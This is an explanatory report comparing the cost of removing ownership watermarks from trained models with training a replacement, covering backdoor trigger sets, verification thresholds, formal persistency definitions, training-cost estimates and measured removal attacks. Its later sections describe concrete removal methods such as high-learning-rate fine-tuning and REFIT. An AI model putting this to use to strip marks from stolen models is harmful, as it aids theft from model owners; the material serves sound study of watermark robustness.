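# The cost of removing a watermark from a model compared with training a new one

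## Ownership marks in trained models

A watermark in a trained AI model is a signal that the developer deliberately adds to the model so that they can later show that someone else's copy derives from it. The watermark does not prevent copying. Developers have reason to want watermarks because models are expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy. How well a watermark protects a model depends on how much it costs to remove, and on whether the person removing it could have trained their own model for the same money.

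### Weights and copies

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine its output for an input such as a question or a photograph. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples until the outputs serve the developers' objective, as the NTIA, a US government agency, explains in its account of openly released models. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

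RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. These figures are hard to reconcile, since three years of 3.5-fold growth would multiply the cost by more than 40, but public estimates are rough. Salaries add to these costs. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 to research staff.

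Someone who copies the finished weights pays for none of this. Even the largest models' weights, which run to terabytes, fit on a few ordinary hard drives. To use them, the new holder needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, and RAND points out that the weights themselves may reveal it. The holder also needs computers to run the model, and the same report put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The owner cannot recall a copy. People who have downloaded the weights can pass them on, and the French company Mistral AI published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

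Developers can lose control of their models in several ways. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. In the other case, the team behind Llama3-V built it on another group's freely available model without giving credit, and withdrew it after public criticism. Developers who sell models also worry that customers will resell them.

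### Where a mark can sit

A developer can put a watermark in a model's weights or in its behaviour. To mark the weights, the developer picks a secret string of bits and trains the model so that a secret calculation on some of the weights produces that string. Verification, the owner's test of whether a suspect model carries the mark, then requires white-box access, which means having the suspect model's weights. To mark the behaviour, the developer trains the model to give unusual answers to chosen secret inputs. This is a backdoor watermark, and the inputs and their expected answers form its trigger set. Verifying it needs only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to the suspect model and read its outputs.

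A thief who sells a service built on a stolen model has no reason to hand over the weights, so Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, considers white-box verification unrealistic in many situations. Most black-box marks still rely on backdoors, according to *VertMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models in specialised fields.

"Fingerprint" is a broader term than "watermark" and covers any feature that identifies a model, whether someone planted it or it arose by itself in training. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for unplanted fingerprints. They take a multiple-choice question and search for extra text that makes the protected model switch to a particular answer it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. Models derived from the protected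 one tend to switch to the same answer, and independently trained models do so less often. An owner can use this method on a model that is already in circulation, when it is too late to plant a fingerprint.

### One hundred odd pictures

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a small, much-studied backdoor watermark. The marked model sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. To mark the model, the owner gathers 100 abstract images that belong to none of the classes and assigns each a class at random. One image, for example, got the label "automobile".

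The owner then trains the model on the ordinary photographs and adds two of the odd pictures to every batch. A neural network has more weights than its task needs, so it can memorise a hundred arbitrary answers with little harm to its performance on that task. Adi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.42 per cent on ordinary photographs without the mark and 93.81 per cent with it. When they added the mark to a finished model by further training, the accuracy was 93.65 per cent. Both marked models gave the expected answer to all 100 odd pictures.

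Before releasing the model, the owner should also publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, which fixes the set's contents without revealing them. Otherwise, anyone could collect pictures that a model happens to label strangely and claim that they were its secret trigger set all along.

If a rival service appears later, the owner sends it the 100 pictures and counts how many answers match the list. An untouched copy of the marked model matches all 100. An unrelated model should match the labels the owner drew only by chance, about one time in ten, which gives about 10 matches. The unmarked model of Adi and colleagues matched 7, and on a similar task with a hundred classes it matched 1, both close to chance.

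Real cases fall in between, and the owner has to set a threshold in advance. A threshold of 100 matches could miss a copy that lost some of the odd answers when its new holder adapted or compressed it, while a threshold of 11 would flag many unmarked models, since their scores scatter around 10. If each answer is an independent one-in-ten guess, the standard deviation is 3, and about one unmarked model in 25 reaches 16 matches.

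In *SoK*, a large comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured the scatter directly. They ran 100 random trigger sets on 30 unmarked models and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would have a 5 per cent chance of crossing it. For the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the threshold was just above 15 matches in 100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the same procedure gave a threshold below 1 in 100.

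A false match occurs when an independently trained model passes the test. A 5 per cent risk of one may be acceptable for comparing methods, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of theft, because an owner who tested a hundred innocent services would accuse about five of them. Raising the threshold to 50 matches nearly eliminates false matches, since the chance of reaching 50 by pure guessing is about 6 in 10²⁴. However, it also makes the mark easier to defeat. The holder of an exact copy has to spoil 85 of the 100 answers to get under the threshold of Lukas and colleagues, but only 51 to get under a threshold of 50. The work needed to remove a mark therefore depends partly on how sure the owner wants to be that a match is real.

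*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a judge in an ownership dispute might set the score above which a model counts as a stolen copy. The judge could train several independent models and use their highest score. This gives a low threshold that catches most stolen copies but may also wrongly flag an independently trained model. Using the lowest score among deliberately made copies reduces that risk but lets a thief avoid detection with modest changes to the model. Liu and colleagues think an average over both groups is the most sensible choice in practice.

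They also show that a dishonest accuser can produce false matches deliberately, by filling the trigger set with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead many models in the same way. Independently trained models then give the "secret" answers too. In realistic settings, such claims succeeded against every scheme they tested and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. The timestamp did not prevent this, because the accuser can prepare the pictures before the suspect model exists. A high score is therefore good evidence of copying only if the trigger set was made honestly, for example by assigning random labels to random pictures.

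Anyone who sees the trigger set during verification can later train the model to stop giving the odd answers. The owner therefore has to rely on a judge who will keep the set secret, plant several trigger sets and reveal them one at a time, or use a more elaborate cryptographic proof that keeps the pictures hidden.

### Marks in models and marks in text

For chatbots, "watermark" usually means a pattern in generated text that shows a machine wrote it, rather than a mark of who owns the model. In a common method, the software running the model uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green words before picking the next word. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green words and find more of them than chance would produce.

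A text mark of this sort shows where a passage came from. It is little help in establishing who owns the model behind a rival service, because the green list is applied by the software that runs the model. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can run them with other software and get unmarked text. Developers can train a model to imitate marked text, so that the weights themselves produce the mark and any copy does too, but in the experiments the survey cites, this behavior faded quickly under further training. The rest of this report covers the removal of marks in models.

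### What the holder of a copy can do

Someone with an unauthorised copy of a marked model has seven options, which differ in cost and in how they affect the mark.

- Use the copy as it is. This costs nothing beyond running the model, and the mark stays intact. The danger depends on exposure: Boenisch notes that a thief who runs the model in private, with no outside users, may well never be found out, because the owner has nowhere to send the trigger set.

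- Remove the mark, which means changing the model so that verification fails while the model stays about as useful. Lukas and colleagues allow a loss of at most five percentage points of accuracy. The obvious tool is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its first training used. Other methods delete some of the weights or round them off.

- Hide the mark. In evasion the mark stays in the weights, and the holder filters or alters what goes in or comes out so that verification fails. A service can blur or compress every picture before the model sees it, for instance, or look out for suspicious inputs and change the answers to them. A thief with several stolen models can have them vote, so that the odd answers of any one are lost among the rest. The work recurs with every query for as long as the service runs.

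- Extract a new model. The holder puts many questions to the marked model and trains a second one on its answers, a practice that also goes by the name of distillation. Black-box access suffices, so people who never obtained the weights can do it too, and the mark may or may not carry over. The practice is a live political matter. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, as reported by Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

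- Train from scratch, that is, produce a comparable model from random weights without using the marked one. The result carries no mark, and the full price of training falls due. Nobody can close off this route to a person with enough money and data, which is why formal definitions of a mark that is hard to remove take its cost as their limit. Boenisch adds a doubt about much of the research on removal: many published attacks assume that the thief has plenty of data, and a thief with that much data might as well train a model honestly.

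- Buy a licence. The mark remains and does no harm, since the holder now has permission.

- Take a free model. Many developers publish weights for anyone to download, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a widespread view that such models trail OpenAI's best closed ones by three to six months. Free models often come with licence terms of their own, so this course can shade into buying a licence. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model without disclosing that it rested on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out only after Kimi employees had examined the new model themselves. Cursor turned out to have a commercial licence through a partner company, and Moonshot, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026),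 called the arrangement authorised and congratulated the Cursor team.

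## Training from scratch as the yardstick

A watermark cannot stop an attacker from training a new model, so researchers compare the cost of removing the watermark with the cost of training from scratch.

### The unremovability game

Adi and colleagues, who marked a model with 100 abstract pictures, also tried to define an unremovable mark. Their definition is a game between the owner and an attacker, a common device in cryptography.

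1. The owner trains a model, chooses a secret trigger set and teaches it to the model. The owner also publishes a verification key, which is a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set.
2. The attacker receives the marked model and the verification key, and may ask for the correct label of any input. The attacker then hands back a model.
3. The attacker wins if this model is about as accurate as the original but fails verification.

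A mark is unremovable if every attacker who works in polynomial time has a negligible chance of winning. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and cryptographers use it as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

No watermark can meet this definition if we take it literally. Adi and colleagues define training as a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only correct labels, which the attacker receives in the game. The attacker can therefore discard the marked model and use the owner's method to train a new one that is about as accurate. Because the new model was not trained on the trigger set, it will match the secret answers only by chance, so it will fail verification and the attacker will win almost every time.

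Adi and colleagues list two trivial cases that a useful definition has to exclude. In one, the attacker submits a model that has no watermark but is too inaccurate to be useful. In the other, the attacker trains a model from scratch. They write that an attacker with unlimited computing and unlimited labels can always cheat in this second way, but in their game the attacker needs only the resources for one ordinary training run.

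### Persistency

They solve this by limiting the attacker's running time, and they call the resulting property persistency. Suppose a procedure takes a marked model and produces an accurate, unmarked model within time *t*. If the mark is persistent, the same procedure must also produce an accurate model within time *t* when it starts from any other model, even a useless one with random weights. Having the marked copy therefore saves the attacker no time.

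The published definition of persistence seems to have one condition reversed. In both the conference version and the preprint, it applies to procedures whose output is "at least (1−ε) accurate on b", where *b* is the backdoor and ε is a small error rate. The natural reading is that the output still gives the secret answers, so the mark is intact. That can't be the intended meaning, because no mark would then be persistent. A procedure that returns every model unchanged would meet the condition when given an accurate, marked model. The definition would then require the same procedure to turn a useless model into an accurate one, which it can't do.

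The proof later in the paper makes clear that Adi and colleagues consider the backdoor removed when the attacker's model assigns the true label to at least a share 1−ε of the trigger inputs. Abstract pictures have no true label, so the equivalent condition for them is that the model no longer gives the secret answers.

With this reading, the proof that a persistent backdoor makes a good watermark is fairly short. The commitment hides the trigger set, so the verification key does not help the attacker. If an attacker could still remove the mark in much less time than training takes, then by persistency the same attack would turn a useless model into an accurate one in that time. The attack would therefore be a much faster way to train a model, and the proof assumes that none exists.

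One limit of this result is that it assumes a persistent backdoor exists. Whether a particular mark in a particular neural network is persistent has to be tested by experiment, and a single fast removal method is enough to show that it isn't. In their experiments, Adi and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune on as many examples, and for as many passes, as the owner had used in training.

The other limit is that the proof covers only attackers who undo nearly all of the backdoor, although an attacker can win the game by undoing much less. In the formal scheme, verification fails once the model misses more than a share ε of the secret answers. For a model with a 6.2 per cent error rate, like the marked one that Adi and colleagues trained from scratch, an attacker would need to spoil only seven answers out of 100.

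Adi and colleagues chose to limit the attacker's time because this is standard practice in cryptography. They note that one could instead allow unlimited computing power and restrict access to correct labels, or combine the two limits. The choice matters because some attackers lack computing power and others lack data.

### Would an attacker rather build a model?

Some researchers have argued that removal is not a serious threat even when it is possible. Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, proposed a backdoor watermark for models on phones and other small devices. They argued that adapting a trained model costs about as much as training one, if not more, and that with such resources and expertise "an attacker would have built a model on their own".

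Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, quote this argument and reply that it ignores the work of preparing data. They cite a 2016 industry survey in which data scientists spent around 80 per cent of their time preparing and managing data. An attacker with access to a watermarked model can collect unlabelled pictures from public sources and use the model to label them. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed several backdoor watermarks without any labelled data of their own, and concluded that this takes "significantly less effort than training a new model".

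The reply is strong for image classifiers, which usually learn from examples labelled by people. As a rough illustration, suppose that data preparation makes up 80 per cent of a model's cost and computing the other 20 per cent. An attacker who pays the full computing cost but gets the data almost free still saves nearly four fifths of the total. But the survey measured how data scientists spend their working hours, so it is weak evidence for how the cost is actually split.

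The reply is weaker for language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, which requires no labels. Developers still have to collect and filter the text, but several groups now publish their finished datasets. Private data, such as a company's own records, remains expensive or impossible for outsiders to replace.

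Guo and Potkonjak's premise about computing also fails for large language models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computing used to train various models. One group adapted an existing Llama model with 70 billion parameters (weights) for Southeast Asia by training it on 200 billion more tokens. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips used to train models. Training Apertus-70B, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million GPU-hours. The adaptation therefore took a little over 1 per cent as much computing, and most fine-tuning uses far less text.

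An attacker who can afford to train a new model may still choose to remove the watermark from an existing one. A company that could pay $1 million for a training run has a reason to spend $10,000 on removal instead, if removal works and the company is willing to break the law.

### The removal cost ratio

The comparison is easier to discuss as a single number:

**Removal cost ratio = cost of removing the mark ÷ cost of training an equally good model from scratch**

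An attacker who starts from the marked copy saves nothing if the ratio is 1, and saves 99 per cent of the cost of training a new model if it is 0.01. Calling a watermark persistent amounts to claiming that the ratio, measured in running time, is not much below 1.

The training cost in this ratio is what the attacker would pay to train a new model using the cheapest method available at the time. It may be much lower than what the owner originally spent. The costs of removal and training both include more than computing.

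| Cost | Removing the mark | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Further training or other changes to the weights, and tests of the result | Every stage of training, and tests of the result |
| Data and labels | Examples for the further training, which the marked model may be able to label | The whole training set, with its collection, filtering and labelling |
| Failed attempts | Runs that leave the mark in place or damage the model | Crashed runs, and trial runs to choose data and settings |
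| Skill | Someone who can carry out a known removal method | A team that can prepare the data and run a large cluster of chips |
| Lost accuracy | Any drop in the quality of the model | None, but the new model has to match only the copy as removal left it |

An attacker without the trigger set can't run the owner's test, so they can't be sure whether an attempt to remove the mark has failed. A cautious attacker will therefore continue for longer than necessary. Published experiments usually leave out this extra work, because the researchers who remove the mark can also check for it.

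The ratio can be very different for computing and for data. Suppose an attacker uses a marked classifier to label public pictures, then trains a new model on those labels. The attacker needs no human labels, so the ratio for labels is close to zero. But training the new model takes about as much computing as training any other model of its size, so the ratio for computing is close to 1. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe their own version of this attack as computationally inefficient, but useful because it avoids the work of preparing data.

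Removing a watermark can also take little computing but a lot of data. Suppose the owner trained a model by going through 50,000 labelled pictures 100 times, and an attacker can remove the mark by going through the same pictures once. The attack takes 1 per cent of the original computing but all of the original data. It would suit a rival that already has a similar dataset, but would be of little use to someone who has only the weights.

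The ratio in dollars between removing a watermark and training a new model depends on who the attacker is. Computing costs matter most for a competitor with its own data, while data may be the larger obstacle for someone with a few rented chips and no dataset. The number of training steps or the number of examples alone gives only part of the ratio.

### The price of a training run

The computing needed to train a language model is fairly easy to estimate. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. A second calculation then runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, and this takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

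**Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

The Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use for training, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40 per cent of the maximum, the run takes about 59,000 H100-hours, which costs about $118,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A cluster of 1,024 chips would finish in about two and a half days.

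This is the cost of one successful pretraining run. It omits collecting and filtering the text, trial runs, crashes and salaries. It also omits post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or works through problems. Some developers publish full accounts of their training, which show how much these omissions matter.

### What documented models cost

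*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. The institute released the training data, the code, the final weights and copies of the models from each stage of training. The largest model has 32 billion parameters. The version built for step-by-step reasoning took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The paper puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour.

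At the other end of the scale, *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model for less than $6,900 in computing. The team used consumer graphics cards (RTX 5090s) and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. They also released their data, code and weights. The table compares these two models and Apertus-70B with the formula's predictions for the same parameter and token counts.

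| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Formula, at 40% of maximum | Reported use | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 12,000 H100-hours | 22,500 RTX 5090-hours | $6,900 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 780,000 H100-hours | 1.38 million H100-hours | $2.75 million |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million H100-hours | 6 million H200-hours | About $12 million at $2 an hour |

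The formula underestimates the cost of the two larger models. Olmo's main pretraining stage alone took about 977,000 H100-hours, including restarts after crashes, so the chips ran at about 30 per cent of their maximum speed, as did those used for Apertus. At that rate, the example with 7 billion parameters would cost about $157,000 instead of $118,000.

The rest of the gap for Olmo comes mostly from later stages. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days, partly because the team repeated each stage with different settings. The total also counts the whole cluster for the first nine and a half days, when pretraining used only half of it.

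The formula overestimates the cost of Puro-2B. At $2 an hour, 12,000 H100-hours would cost about $24,000, more than three times what Luo and colleagues report. Their graphics cards needed more hours, but each hour cost only about 31 cents. Using the same accounting, they estimate that SmolLM3-3B, another openly documented model, would cost $719,000 to reproduce, and that Llama-3.2-3B cost more than $1.5 million to train. Both are larger than Puro-2B, so better methods explain only part of the difference. Still, the examples show that what an owner paid to train a model can be a poor guide to what a replacement would cost.

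None of these totals includes the research that came before the final run. Ettinger and colleagues note that their 56 days mostly reflect the use of a recipe they had already worked out, and that substantial changes or new research ideas could take much longer. For example, the experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of training data, used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs brought the project's total to about 51,000. Training a single model with 4 billion parameters took only 1,700 of those hours.

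Someone who follows a published recipe can skip most of this research, so fully documented models make training from scratch cheaper. This raises the ratio of removal cost to training cost for watermarked models of similar quality. Someone willing to use an open model unchanged doesn't have to pay for a training run either.

The results from Luo and colleagues can also be used to put a price on lost accuracy. Their $6,900 model comes close to Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model across 15 benchmarks, and a shorter run costing about $4,400 beat the older Qwen2-1.5B. Suppose an attacker spends $200 to remove a watermark from a model of the better quality. If the model loses no accuracy, removal costs about 2.9 per cent as much as training an equally good one. If removal reduces the model to the level of the cheaper run, an equally good one would have cost only $4,400 to train, and the ratio rises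 to about 4.6 per cent. A drop of a few benchmark points can therefore eliminate much of the expected saving.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The cost of training a model of a given quality falls over time as developers find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three Llama families. The models in a family were trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computing, so the differences between them show how much capability extra computing adds. They attributed the remaining gains of the leading models to better methods.

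On their scale, a model gains 0.168 points when its computing increases by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Better methods add 0.297 points a year without any extra computing. The computing needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This would change the removal cost ratio quickly. Suppose that removing a mark from the model with 7 billion parameters costs $1,000, which is less than 1 per cent of the $118,000 training cost. After one year, an equally good model would cost about $20,000 to train, and the ratio would be about 5 per cent. After two years it would be about 30 per cent, and after three years removal would cost more than training a new model. The ratio would rise even though the mark was no stronger. Removal methods may also get cheaper, which would slow the rise.

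The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, depending on which Llama family they used. They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally, but said they had too little data to test this.

Other research suggests that the assumption is wrong. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where these gains came from by training small models with and without particular innovations. At small scale, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

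Much of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The largest transformers in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scale as established. It also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing to use them.

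Researchers have tested many removal methods on small image classifiers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a removal-to-training ratio of 1 per cent would take more than eight years to reach 100 per cent. Small language models may be improving faster than the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Luo and colleagues found that reordering the training data and averaging several late versions of the model made the final phase of their training recipe 2.4 times more cost-efficient.

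For the largest models, developers publish much less. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to a proposal that companies use this measure to set shared limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training. A reply to the post notes that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

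Training with 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $140 million if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour each. This is roughly 1,200 times the cost of the example with 7 billion parameters. Few attackers could afford it, and those who could would still not have Anthropic's data or methods.

Kaplan's figures also show why an estimate that covers only pretraining can be too low. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises tasks and receives scores for its answers. Anyone who wanted to train an equally good model would have to pay for that stage too.

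While the cost of matching an existing model falls, the leading companies spend more each year on new ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These totals include spending on more than training. The removal cost ratio is therefore likely to be lowest when a large model is new, and to rise as other developers learn to match it for less.

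## Removing a backdoor watermark by further training

The most studied way to remove a backdoor watermark is to keep training the marked model without the trigger set. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used small image classifiers, which a single graphics card can train in a few minutes to a few days. Two research teams timed both the removal and the original training, so their results give a measured ratio of removal time to training time.

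The experiments used three common kinds of trigger. A logo mark puts the same word or shape on many ordinary photographs and gives them all the same wrong label. A noise mark does this with a fixed pattern of random specks. The third kind uses pictures unrelated to the model's task, such as the abstract images that Adi and colleagues used.

### Why further training erases secret answers

At each step of training, the model answers a batch of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers less wrong. Adi and colleagues put two abstract pictures in every batch, so the software corrected the model whenever it began to lose a secret answer. If someone continues the training without those pictures, each step fits the weights only to ordinary photographs, and nothing restores a secret answer that a step happens to disturb.

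Training on ordinary photographs cannot restore the secret answers because those answers are exceptions. Thousands of photographs of cars train the model to recognise wheels and windows, but none of them trains it to label a particular abstract picture an automobile. Shafieinejad and colleagues therefore treat the trigger set as a group of outliers, which the model memorises separately from its main task.

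Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This helps an attacker remove the watermark, but it is hard to control. If the attacker has only a few photographs to train on, the model may forget its ordinary task along with the watermark's secret answers. The removal methods therefore differ mainly in how they protect accuracy on the ordinary task.

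### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on ordinary labelled examples. Adi and colleagues tried this on their own watermark and found that the watermark survived. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *REFIT*, traced this result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned at a rate 100 times lower than the starting rate of the original training. A model that already classifies its training photographs well has few errors to correct, so such small steps barely changed it.

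Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment but doubled the learning rate every 20 passes through the data. At the higher rates, each doubling made the model worse at ordinary photographs, but it recovered over the following passes. The share of secret answers kept falling, because large steps disturb everything the model has learned and training on the attacker's data restores only its skill with ordinary photographs.

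The attacker needs the model's weights and some labelled examples. Further training changes the weights but keeps the model's design. The method's weakness is that it lowers accuracy when examples are scarce. With a fifth of the training data for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy fell by up to five percentage points.

REFIT, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adds two protections. The first, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that matter most for the ordinary task. Fine-tuning then minimises:

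**Ordinary error + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²**

θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θᵢ\* is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the attacker estimates Fᵢ from ordinary examples, weights that matter only for the secret answers get a low Fᵢ, and fine-tuning can change them with little penalty.

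The second protection is extra data. Before fine-tuning, the attacker collects unlabelled pictures and has the marked model label them. Many of the labels are meaningless, because the pictures may show things outside the model's classes, but training on them still pushes the new model towards the old model's behaviour.

The table shows results for models that carried a watermark made of abstract pictures. The last dataset, ImageNet32, is a version of ImageNet with very small pictures, and the tests used 500 of its classes. "Best version" means the most accurate result from any combination of the two protections.

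| Labelled data the attacker has | Trained from scratch on that data | Basic fine-tuning | Best version of REFIT | Marked model before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 87.4% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet32, 10% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
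| ImageNet32, 50% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

In every case, the number of matches with the secret answers fell below the threshold. Chen and colleagues had set the threshold at 20 matches in 100 for CIFAR-10 and 10 in 100 for CIFAR-100, so that none of ten unmarked models would cross it.

An attacker with 10 per cent of the ImageNet32 labels gets a model that is 19 percentage points more accurate by stealing one and removing its watermark than by training a new one. With 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels, the gain is only one point. Stealing a model therefore helps attackers with little data the most, but they also find it hardest to remove the watermark without damaging the model.

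Chen and colleagues also tried removing watermarks without labelled data, using only pictures that the marked model had labelled. For the mark made of abstract pictures, this lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by between 6 and 7 on CIFAR-100. For another mark, which uses unaltered training photographs with wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.3 points.

Fine-tuning usually finished within 20 passes over the attacker's data. For an attacker with a fifth of the training set, that takes as much computation as four passes over the whole set, while training such a classifier from scratch typically takes dozens. Adding unlabelled pictures increases the computation.

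Removing a watermark can take almost no extra work when the attacker wants the model for a different task. Chen and colleagues adapted a watermarked CIFAR-10 model to STL-10, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled pictures. Fine-tuning without trying to remove the watermark gave 82.9 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate removed the watermark and gave 82.8 per cent. The attacker had to fine-tune the model anyway, so the only extra work was choosing a suitable learning rate.

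### Regularisation followed by fine-tuning

Shafieinejad and colleagues base their white-box attack on a common remedy for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises individual examples instead of learning general patterns. The remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights during training. They regularise the whole model strongly, since an attacker does not know which layers hold the mark. This removes the secret answers but also makes the model less accurate. To recover the lost accuracy, they then fine-tune it on new pictures labelled by the original marked model.

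The attacker needs the weights and suitable unlabelled pictures, but doesn't need to know the trigger set. Shafieinejad and colleagues compared this attack with a black-box attack, in which the attacker trains a new model from random weights on the marked model's answers. The table gives their times in minutes. Each ratio, calculated from those times, is the attack's time divided by the owner's time to train the marked model.

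| Dataset and mark | Training the marked model | White-box removal | Ratio | Black-box removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 3.5 | 0.59 | 17% | 3.6 | 103% |
| MNIST, noise | 2.6 | 0.77 | 30% | 4.1 | 158% |
| MNIST, abstract images | 2.6 | 2.1 | 81% | 5.0 | 192% |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 166 | 20 | 12% | 244 | 147% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 | 20 | 11% | 208 | 117% |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 112 | 33 | 29% | 158 | 141% |
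| CIFAR-100, abstract images | 203 | 10 | 5% | 177 | 87% |

White-box removal took between 5 and 81 per cent as long as training. The highest figure comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which training takes only a few minutes, so a one-minute difference changes the ratio greatly. On the two harder datasets, the ratio was never above 30 per cent.

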